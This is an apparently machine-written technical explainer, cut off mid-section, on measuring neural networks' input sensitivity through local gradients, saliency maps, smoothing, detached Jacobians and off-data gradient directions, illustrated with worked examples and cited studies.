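# Measuring input sensitivity in neural networks: local gradients and averages over the data

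## What it means for a network to be sensitive to an input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Its sensitivity to an input is how much its output depends on that input. Researchers measure sensitivity to find out which parts of an image led to a label, which words in a text drove a prediction, or which internal parts of a language model affect which others. Some measurements use derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes as an input moves very slightly away from a particular value. Others average over the inputs and internal states that occur together in real data. The two kinds often give different results for the same network, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things.

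### Inputs, activations and outputs

A network takes in a list of numbers x1, x2, ..., such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and processes them in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers could only compute weighted sums of the inputs plus constants.

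In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) write a network as two functions applied in turn, f(x) = g(h(x)). The function h turns the input into the activations of a chosen layer, and g turns those activations into the output. One can then study sensitivity to an input using f, or sensitivity to an activation using g alone.

The derivative of a function at a point is the value that the ratio of the change in output to the change in input approaches as the change in input shrinks towards zero. For the function x² at x = 3, the derivative is 6. A step from 3 to 3.01 raises the square by 0.0601, about six times the step. ReLU has derivative 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It has no derivative at exactly zero, but the usual convention is to use 0 there, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes.

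A function of several inputs has one derivative for each input, which measures how fast the output changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. The local gradient is the list of these derivatives at one point. For the product x1·x2, the local gradient is (5, 2) at the point (2, 5) and (0, 2) at (2, 0), so it depends on the point. Only a weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere. If a function has several outputs, each output has its own row of derivatives, and the table of these rows is the Jacobian. Adding x1 + x2 as a second output gives a Jacobian at (2, 5) with rows (5, 2) and (1, 1).

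Averages over data need two more terms. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely it spreads. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. A joint distribution records how often combinations of values occur. For example, neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, which one can learn only by looking at the pixels together, not from how often each one is bright.

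Language models bring some vocabulary of their own. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, which a final step converts into a probability. At each position in the text the model maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what these internal states contain, describes it as a shared memory: every layer reads from it and writes to it, and a fixed matrix turns its last state into logits. A feature is a component of the activations that is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. Researchers look for features because single units are hard to interpret. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain, a unit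 often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. (Papers on explaining predictions also use "feature" for an ordinary input such as a pixel, which is a different sense of the word.)

### Two questions about the same input

Asking whether an input matters can mean asking how much the output would change if that input changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. It can also mean asking how much of the output's variation over real data is associated with that input. These two questions can have opposite answers, even for a linear model.

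*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast of a saver's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums in two investments. The local gradient is (1.05, 10) for every saver, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if a saver has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses the gradient's order.

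Those last two figures still describe only one saver. If x1 differs between savers by tens of thousands of dollars and x2 by a few hundred, most of the variation in final capital comes from x1. But if every saver had put $100,000 into the first investment, x1 would explain none of the differences between savers, even though it would still be the largest part of everyone's total. An input's contribution to one output, usually called its attribution, therefore differs from both its local gradient and its share of the variation over the data.

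Contribution and sensitivity can differ even more in a nonlinear function. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of explanation methods for networks in geoscience, uses the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point where both inputs are zero. The output there is 1, all of it from the cosine, yet the derivative is 1 with respect to X1 and 0 with respect to X2. Contributions are also measured in units of the output, while derivatives are measured in units of output per unit of input. Recording the first investment in thousands of dollars would therefore raise its derivative from 1.05 to 1,050, but the forecast and the $105,000 contribution would stay the same. This is a good reason to distrust any ranking by raw derivatives when the inputs have different units.

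Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should report an input's contribution to the output or the output's sensitivity to that input. Ancona and colleagues think it should usually report the contribution, and they reserve local gradients for working out how to change an input in order to change the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* treats the two as equally valuable. Many attribution methods also require the contributions of all inputs to add up to the difference between the output and some baseline output. Leino and colleagues see no reason to require this of sensitivities, and they seem to be right, since sensitivities are rates of change and have no total they ought to match.

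### Theoretical sensitivity and learned behaviour

A trained network gives an output for every possible input, including arrays of random pixels. Training compares its outputs with the desired ones only on the training examples, so it constrains the network's outputs on other inputs only indirectly. Learned behaviour is what the network does on inputs like its training data. Theoretical sensitivity is how its output would respond to a change that the data rarely or never contain.

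Both are facts about the same weights, so the weights alone may not be enough to tell them apart. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions an earlier observation about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the direct connections between the model's features go unused across millions of tokens because the two connected features are never active together. Someone who saw only the strength of such a connection could easily mistake it for part of how the model works.

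Leino and colleagues try to define their measure so that it excludes theoretical sensitivity. They argue that a deep network's behaviour away from the data is unpredictable, so they require that two functions with identical derivatives on the data receive identical scores, whatever the functions do elsewhere. This requirement restricts the points at which derivatives are taken, but not their directions. Even at a genuine photograph, a derivative describes a change to one pixel alone, and that change may produce an image that no camera would record.

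Theoretical sensitivity can still matter a great deal in practice, because a network may receive inputs unlike its training data. An attacker can create such inputs through adversarial perturbation, which alters a genuine input very slightly in a way chosen to disrupt the output. Ancona and colleagues name constructing these perturbations as a practical use for local gradients. The data may also change without an attacker. If a network gives a large weight to a sensor reading that hardly varied during training, its predictions will look steady until the sensor starts to drift. A response that the training data never triggered is therefore relevant to someone assessing security or reliability, even though it is not evidence of what the network learned to do.

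### Size, place and distribution

Measuring sensitivity requires deciding how large a change to consider, where to consider it, and how the inputs vary together. Papers often leave these decisions implicit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions and that many disagreements between methods come from unstated ones. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

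*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) contrasts two ways of finding the parts of an image that matter, one using large changes to the input and the other tiny ones. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a small grey square across a picture and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. Covering part of a picture is a change of realistic size, but it takes hundreds of runs of the network for a single image. The gradient gives the sensitivity to every pixel in one backward pass, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that switching an input off requires a replacement value, and good ones are hard to find, whereas a derivative needs none.

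Where to measure sensitivity is a separate choice. The grey square and the gradient both describe one picture, but one can repeat either on thousands of pictures and average the results. Leino and colleagues make this choice explicit by asking the user to name a "distribution of interest", which may be a single image, all the images of cats, or the whole dataset. One can also average over the entire input space instead of the data. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from the squared derivative. If one adds a very small random amount with mean zero to an input, the expected squared change in the output is roughly the squared derivative times the expected square of that amount. Integrating the squared derivative over the entire input space gives a global measure, and scientists use measures of this kind on environmental, biological and geophysical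 models. Such a measure makes sense for a simulation with a few physical parameters, but most of the input space for images is noise, so an integral that weights every point equally would reveal very little about how a network responds to photographs.

The words "local" and "global" also have more than one meaning. Engineers have long called a sensitivity analysis local if the inputs stay near one point and global if they vary over their whole range. Ancona and colleagues call the effect of setting one pixel to zero a "global" attribution, even for a single picture, because the change is measured from a baseline and not from the immediate surroundings of the input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the same procedure a global perturbation within a local explanation, and stresses that the size of the perturbation is independent of whether the explanation is local or global.

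The distribution matters because inputs rarely vary one at a time. When one fixes some inputs and averages over the rest, one can draw the rest without regard to the fixed values, or as they occur in the data alongside those values. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two procedures agree in general only if the inputs are independent of one another. The first can present the network with combinations that never occur, and the second can make an input that the network ignores seem important because it accompanies one that the network uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that which risk to accept depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction about them need an answer about the model, while scientists who use a model to discover which variables matter in nature need an answer about the data. The grey square also involves this choice,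 since a patch that continues the surrounding scene would test the network differently than a blank one.

### An example with three inputs

A very small network is enough to bring out all of these differences:

f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2

The network f has one internal unit, with activation ReLU(x1 − 1). While x1 is below 1, the unit stays at zero and f rises with x1. Above 1, the unit's activation cancels any further rise. The part of f that involves x1 comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) and compare the inputs 0 and 2. The two formulas describe the same function, which equals x1 up to 1 and stays at 1 above that.

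The data contain three inputs, although the formula uses only two of them.

| Input | Values in the data | Role in f |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 or 2, with equal chance | raises f until x1 reaches 1, and has no further effect above that |
| x2 | mean 0, standard deviation 0.01, independent of x1 | enters f with a coefficient of 10 |
| x3 | always equal to x1 | none |

x1 and x3 are each 0 half the time and 2 half the time, but only the pairs (0, 0) and (2, 2) occur in the data. If x1 and x3 were independent, (0, 2) and (2, 0) would be just as common. Because the two values always match, changing x1 alone produces an input that the data never contain, as does setting x1 to any value between 0 and 2.

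Either x2 or x1 could be argued to be the input that matters. x2 has by far the largest coefficient, though it hardly varies. x1 takes its part of the output from 0 to 1, though at x1 = 2 a slightly larger or smaller value would make no difference. x3 seems easier to judge, because the function does not depend on it, and Sundararajan and colleagues hold that such an input must always receive an attribution of zero. But someone who had only a record of the network's inputs and outputs, and could not run it on new inputs, could not tell x3 from x1.

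## The derivative at a single input

Anyone with access to the network itself, not just a record of its inputs and outputs, can tell x3 from x1 by differentiating. To measure sensitivity to an input, one holds the weights fixed and differentiates an output with respect to that input. The standard tool is backpropagation, which is also used in training to differentiate the network's error with respect to the weights.

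### One backward pass

Backpropagation applies the chain rule, which multiplies derivatives along each path from an input to the output and adds the products. A forward pass first runs the network on the input and stores every intermediate value. A backward pass then starts at the output and computes the output's derivative with respect to each intermediate value, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs.

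In the example, f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2, x1 affects the output along two paths. The direct path has derivative 1, and the path through the internal unit has derivative −1 times the derivative of ReLU. At x1 = 2 the unit's input is 1, so the ReLU has derivative 1 and the two paths cancel. At x1 = 0 the unit's input is −1, so the ReLU has derivative 0 and only the direct path contributes. x2 has a single path with derivative 10, and x3 does not affect the output. The local gradient is therefore (1, 10, 0) at x1 = 0 and (0, 10, 0) at x1 = 2.

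Working backwards takes much less computation than working forwards. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the forward method needs one pass per input, which means 150,528 passes for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, while a single backward pass covers every input. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) attributes to Phil Wolfe the general result that computing the gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the function, however many inputs there are. The backward pass requires more memory because it needs the stored values. A Jacobian takes more computation than a gradient because each output needs its own backward pass.

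The gradient gives the best linear approximation to the network at one point. If g1, g2, ... are the derivatives at x, and the inputs change by d1, d2, ..., then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g1·d1 + g2·d2 + ...

and the error becomes negligible relative to the change as the change shrinks towards zero. No other choice of slopes has this property. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, reach the gradient from the opposite direction. They look for the scores that best predict how the output responds to a change in one input, and show that these scores approach the gradient as the change shrinks to zero. For a change of any fixed size, the best scores are usually different ones.

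### From saliency maps to weather forecasts

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied input gradients to a deep image classifier. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight indicates the pixel's importance, and they used the derivative of the class score in place of that weight near a given photograph. For each pixel, they took the absolute derivative for each of the three colour channels, kept the largest, and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. They credit David Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010.

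Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on image labels, but the maps still contained information about where the objects were. They used the maps as a starting point for a segmentation program and entered a 2013 object-location contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on object locations.

Plain gradients are still used, largely because they take little compute. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes them as useful for quick inspection and debugging of image models, but recommends changing the image itself to establish what a model relies on. With language models, researchers differentiate with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, multiplies this gradient by the embedding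 to score how much each word of a question affects each possible answer, partly because this takes only one forward and one backward pass per example. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a similar product during reinforcement learning to reweight the training objective.

Weather forecasters used such derivatives long before neural networks. In physics-based forecasting, they come from adjoint models, separate programs that compute how sensitive a forecast is to its starting conditions and take a lot of work to build. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) points out that backpropagating through a forecasting network also gives these sensitivities. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) backpropagates the forecast error through every six-hour step of GraphCast, a neural weather model, and uses the gradient to correct the forecast's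 initial atmospheric state. Longer forecasts need more memory for the backward pass, so the study uses a coarse version of GraphCast.

These uses assume that a network that forecasts well also responds correctly to small changes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, tested this on simulated convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. They trained four kinds of network on the same simulations, and all four had an average relative error below about 0.12 over 100 steps. They then compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint model of the physical equations, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. The network with the most accurate forecasts averaged about 0.8. The second most accurate, a Swin Transformer, averaged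 about 0.3, no better than the least accurate of the four.

Backpropagation computed the networks' gradients correctly, but the networks misrepresented how the fluid responds to changes. When Chen and colleagues changed the starting conditions, each network responded much as its gradient had predicted. Training had rewarded correct forecasts for the states in the simulations, which constrains the derivatives only indirectly. An accurate gradient can therefore describe a sensitivity that the training data did little to determine.

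### Saturation and units

The zero derivative for x1 at x1 = 2 is an example of saturation, where an input has already had its full effect and a small further change does nothing. The zero correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it is misleading if taken to mean that x1 did not matter for the output.

The derivative of 10 for x2 depends on the units, as in the savings forecast, and would fall to 0.1 if one recorded x2 in hundredths. Two common remedies multiply the derivative by something in the input's own units, either the value of the input or its standard deviation over the data. x1 and x3 each have a standard deviation of 1, and x2 has one of 0.01. For inputs with x2 = 0.01, the results are:

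| Measurement (for x1, x2, x3) | At x1 = x3 = 0 | At x1 = x3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) |
| Gradient times standard deviation | (1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) |

Multiplying the derivative by either the input or its standard deviation makes the score for x2 independent of its units. But multiplying by the input gives x1 a score of zero everywhere in the data, because the input is zero at x1 = 0 and the derivative is zero at x1 = 2. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives x1 ten times the score of x2 at x1 = 0, reflecting the larger effect of a typical variation in x1, but the score for x1 is still zero at x1 = 2. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, is one response to saturation.

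In a weighted sum like the savings forecast, multiplying the derivative by the input gives each input's exact contribution. For other functions, the product estimates the contribution relative to an input of all zeros, so the result depends on what zero represents. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that if an image encodes black as zero, a black ball on a white background would never show up in the result.

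Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks on handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift, so both networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit. The gradients were also identical, but multiplying the gradient by the input produced different maps for the two networks.

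Gradient times input can be almost uncorrelated with the plain gradient. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system with three variables. Its equations are known, so they could calculate the correct answer for each kind of measurement. Plain gradients agreed best with the physical sensitivities, and gradient times input agreed best with those sensitivities multiplied by the input. With signs included, the correlation between the two groups was between −0.08 and 0.02. Gradient times input also measures contributions relative to the all-zero state, which in the system's original coordinates is a state it never visits.

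Many networks receive inputs that are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The derivative with respect to a standardised input is the original derivative times the standard deviation, so a plain gradient may already include this scaling. Chen and colleagues had to convert their networks' gradients back to physical units before comparing them with the adjoint model. Scaling by the standard deviation accounts for how much each input varies in the data, but not for which values of x1 and x3 occur together.

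### Linear pieces

A ReLU unit is on when the sum it receives is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into pieces. It is exactly linear inside each piece, and its gradient can jump at the boundaries.

The function in the example has two linear pieces, which meet at x1 = 1. The gradient at x1 = 0 is exact for any change that keeps x1 below 1: raising x1 by 0.9 raises f by 0.9. For an increase of 2, the gradient predicts that f will rise by 2, but f rises by only 1. The gradient at x1 = 2 predicts no change when x1 drops to 0, but f falls by 1. The data contain x1 only at 0 and 2, so every change in x1 between data points crosses the boundary, and neither gradient predicts its effect correctly.

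The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but it does not determine how far one can move from a real input before the gradient changes. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, examined this in untrained networks with random weights. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The researchers computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

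They explain this by counting paths. The derivative is a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through units that are on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and that a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Then only half the units on for the first input are also on for the second. Over L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2^L of their active paths, which is also the correlation between their derivatives over random choices of the weights. After ten layers, this correlation is about 0.001.

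The problem is much milder in residual networks, where each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Balduzzi and colleagues find that, with normalisation between layers, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L. With 100 layers it is about 0.1, or about 0.7 if the additions are scaled down to a tenth. Language models also have residual connections, so their gradients may be less fragmented than those of plain deep networks. But the theorem doesn't cover their attention layers or trained weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training.

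### Averaging over added noise

*SmoothGrad* tracks a pixel's derivatives in a trained image classifier, Inception v3, along a short line between two images that look the same to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. This could explain why saliency maps often look grainy, although the scattered pixels may really affect the network's decision.

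The proposed remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average:

(1/n) · [∇f(x + e1) + ∇f(x + e2) + ... + ∇f(x + en)]

Here ∇f is the local gradient and e1, ..., en are independent samples of normally distributed noise. With many samples, the result approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each point is the original network's average output over the noise. Judged by eye, the maps were clearest when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

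Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on gradient explanations for handwritten digits. They recorded how much an explanation could change when the image changed slightly, and how badly it predicted the effect of a large change to the image. Smoothing reduced the possible change in the explanation from 0.86 to 0.23 and the prediction error from 4.12 to 1.84. The best possible scores for predicting the effect of the large change had an error of 0.51. In another experiment, sixteen participants used explanations to judge whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed ones, which is what guessing would achieve. With scores designed to predict the effect of removing the picture or the caption, they were right 88% of the time.

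Smoothing does not solve saturation in the three-input example either. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, or 20% of the range of x1, changes the derivative with respect to x1 from 1 to 0.994 at x1 = 0, and from 0 to 0.006 at x1 = 2. These values change only because a few noisy copies cross the boundary at x1 = 1. Much stronger noise would make more copies cross, but the result would depend mainly on the amount of noise.

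SmoothGrad averages the network's derivatives over artificial inputs around a real one, not over the data. The added noise produces values that never occur, such as x1 = 0.3, and breaks the rule that x3 equals x1 because it changes each variable independently. In a photograph, it gives neighbouring pixels unrelated changes, which no change of lighting or viewpoint would do. If the derivatives vary erratically around the real input, averaging gives a steadier number, but that number may still be a theoretical sensitivity.

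### The detached Jacobian

Another line of work aims for a linear description that is exact rather than smooth. Within each piece, a ReLU network with no added constants computes a pure weighted sum of its inputs, so its output y is exactly its Jacobian J times the input x, or y = J·x. The three-input example contains a constant, the −1 inside the ReLU, so this equality does not hold. At x1 = 2, its gradient times the input is 10·x2, while the output is 1 + 10·x2.

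Language models are not piecewise linear, even without bias terms. Their gates multiply one quantity by a nonlinear function of another, their normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their size, and their attention layers compute weights that determine how much each position takes from the others. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on a text, holds the nonlinear gate factors, divisors and attention weights at the values they took on that text, and then differentiates. With these values fixed, the model is linear, and Golden calls its matrix of derivatives the detached Jacobian. It consists of one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the results reproduces the model's output, with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian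 does not reproduce the output. The method worked on six families of models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3.

The matrices also contain recognisable information. Golden split the matrices for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the" into components and looked up the tokens nearest to the strongest ones. Many of these components corresponded to words about bridges and local geography.

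However, a slope that reproduces an output may not predict how the output changes. For example, the Swish function, which several language models use, is x·s(x), where the gate s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1, both s(x) and the output are 0.731. Holding s at this value gives a frozen slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output when multiplied by x. The true derivative is 0.928, because raising x also raises s(x), and multiplying it by x does not reproduce the output. However, the true derivative predicts changes more accurately. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, compared with a predicted rise of 0.093 from the true derivative and 0.073 from the frozen slope.

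The same difference appears in a whole model. Changing one word can change the attention weights on all the others, and the detached Jacobian leaves this out because it holds those weights fixed. Reproducing the output is also a weak test, because infinitely many matrices would pass it. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding and the output each contain 3,072 numbers, so even for a single token the matrix has about 9.4 million entries and only 3,072 equations to satisfy. Golden's matrix is preferable to the others because it is built from the model's own weights and gate values, so it describes how the model combined its inputs on that particular text.

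Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian would be "extremely different" even a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points between them. This is a reasonable defence of the method as an account of one output. However, the smallest real change to a text is to replace, add or remove a whole token, and neither Jacobian necessarily predicts the effect of that change. Golden recomputes the matrices for every new text.

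## Gradients in directions the data never take

Images allow smaller changes than texts do, since a single pixel can be brightened by any amount. But most small changes to an image also lead away from the data. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, encoded as zero. When a network learns to classify the digits, each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on a corner pixel keep their random initial values. The network still has a derivative with respect to that pixel, and this derivative depends on those random weights.

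### Why training leaves most of the gradient free

Most pixels do vary, but they vary together. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi find in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in these images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that images within a single class vary in only about 20 independent ways.

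Researchers describe such data as lying near a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible images. From any photograph, a few directions run along this surface towards similar photographs. The others are off-data directions. The local gradient splits accordingly into two parts at right angles:

g = g_on + g_off

Here g_on points along the surface and g_off points away from it. The network's outputs on the surface determine g_on, which measures how fast the output changes from one realistic image to the next. They do not determine g_off, just as the height of a road does not determine how steep the ground is on either side. Only 20 of the 3,072 directions run along the surface, so more than 99% belong to g_off.

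Melamed and colleagues prove what happens to g_off in a simple case: a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. Every update to a unit's incoming weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of the weights at right angles to the data never changes. With high probability over the random starting weights, the length of g_off at a data point is at least

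√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d))

where k of the m units are on, and ℓ of the d input dimensions are off-data. If half the units are on and 93% of the dimensions are off-data, as in CIFAR-10 with 216 directions kept, the bound is 0.48. If the off-data dimensions greatly outnumber the units, a short off-data step also exists that changes the predicted class, and the same step works for many inputs. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduce the effect. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, although experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that the result may extend to deeper networks.

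Training does build up the part of the gradient that lies along directions the data take. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that, as a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the output came to align with the region that the layer's activations occupy. The paper's theory predicts this alignment, except for a component left over from the random starting weights.

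### A term that is zero on every real input

The three-input example shows how much freedom this leaves. In its data x3 always equals x1, so x3 − x1 is always zero. One can therefore add any multiple of it to the network:

f_c = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2 + c·(x3 − x1)

For every value of c, this function makes the same predictions on the data and has the same training and test error. Its gradient, however, depends on c:

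| c | Gradient at x1 = x3 = 0 | Gradient at x1 = x3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 10, 1) | (−1, 10, 1) |
| 1,000 | (−999, 10, 1,000) | (−1,000, 10, 1,000) |

Each gradient is correct for its own function. With c = 1,000, changing x3 alone would change the output enormously. But no test on inputs from the data could distinguish the three functions.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use the same construction to show how a bank could hide discrimination. Their imaginary bank scores loan applicants by 0.9·gender + 0.1·income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women and income scaled to a similar size. The bias is visible in the gradient, (0.9, 0.1). The bank then adds the tax each applicant has paid as a third input. If tax is always 40% of income, the term 1,000·(0.4·income − tax) is zero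 for every applicant, so adding it to the score changes no decision. But the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender appear negligible.

They also prove a general version for curved surfaces. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any desired gradient map, another classifier gives the same outputs everywhere on the data surface and has nearly the desired gradient. If the surface has d dimensions in a D-dimensional space, and all derivatives are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the desired map is at most d/D. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, this bound is less than 0.01.

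The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a classifier, so Anders and colleagues tried it on three image datasets. They trained a second network to reproduce the original network's outputs while making its explanation look like the number 42, whatever the image showed. The resulting maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images, and a single altered network produced manipulated maps for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

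Their countermeasure is to keep g_on and discard g_off, which is called projecting the gradient onto the surface. For the bank, both the original and the manipulated gradient project to about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), so gender is again the largest component. For images, Anders and colleagues first had to estimate the surface. In two of the datasets, they fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 had too few similar images for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used the Jacobian of its reconstruction step. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. After projection, the maps from the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and attempts to manipulate the projected maps directly were much less successful. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, multiplying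 a gradient by the Jacobian of an image generator also removes the gradient's off-data part, and uses this to steer generated images.

Projection can give credit to an input that the network ignores. In the three-input example, every version of f_c has the projected gradient (0.5, 10, 0.5) at x1 = 0. This is correct if x1 and x3 rise together by the same amount, but it splits the credit equally between them even when c = 0 and the network ignores x3 completely. Projection also assumes that the data fill the surface. In the example x1 is only ever 0 or 2, so adding a multiple of x1·(x1 − 2) to f_c would leave its outputs on the data unchanged but alter its derivative, even along the surface. Real datasets are also finite, and between examples only the training procedure's bias toward some functions over others constrains the network's slope.

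### The same function added to every logit

A classifier's logits have a further freedom that projection cannot remove. The usual final step, called softmax, turns the logits z1, z2, ... into probabilities:

p1 = e^z1 / (e^z1 + e^z2 + ...)

Adding the same number s to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^s. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and so do logits of 7 and 6. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that s can be any function of the input. The gradient of every logit then changes by the gradient of s, while all the probabilities stay the same.

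The bank's extra term changes the output wherever the tax rule fails, but adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged on every possible input, even random noise. It can also alter the logits' gradients in any direction, including along the data surface. This matters in practice because explanation software usually differentiates logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a large image classifier in this way and found that heatmaps based on its logits highlighted the upper left corner of every image. Heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

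Differentiating the difference between two logits avoids the ambiguity, because s cancels. The gradient of a probability is also unaffected by s, but it shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which is another case of saturation.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, so it is surprising that saliency maps of ordinary networks often show the outline of an object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly encode what images of each class look like. If we take e^z1 to be proportional to the joint probability of the image and class 1, the softmax formula follows, and the logit's gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. To test this, they added a training term that pushed the implied probabilities towards the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured, and reducing the match made them less so. With the added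 term, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A recognisable object in a saliency map may therefore reflect how the class typically looks more than how the network distinguishes it from other classes.

### What the gradients of ordinary networks highlight

These constructions use networks that someone has tampered with, so they do not show how misleading gradients usually are. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) designed a test for this, called DiffROAR, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient and make two new datasets. One keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. The other keeps only the pixels with the smallest gradients. They then train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.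 A positive result means that pixels with large gradients contain more information about the class, and a random ranking scores zero on average. New networks are necessary because the original was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

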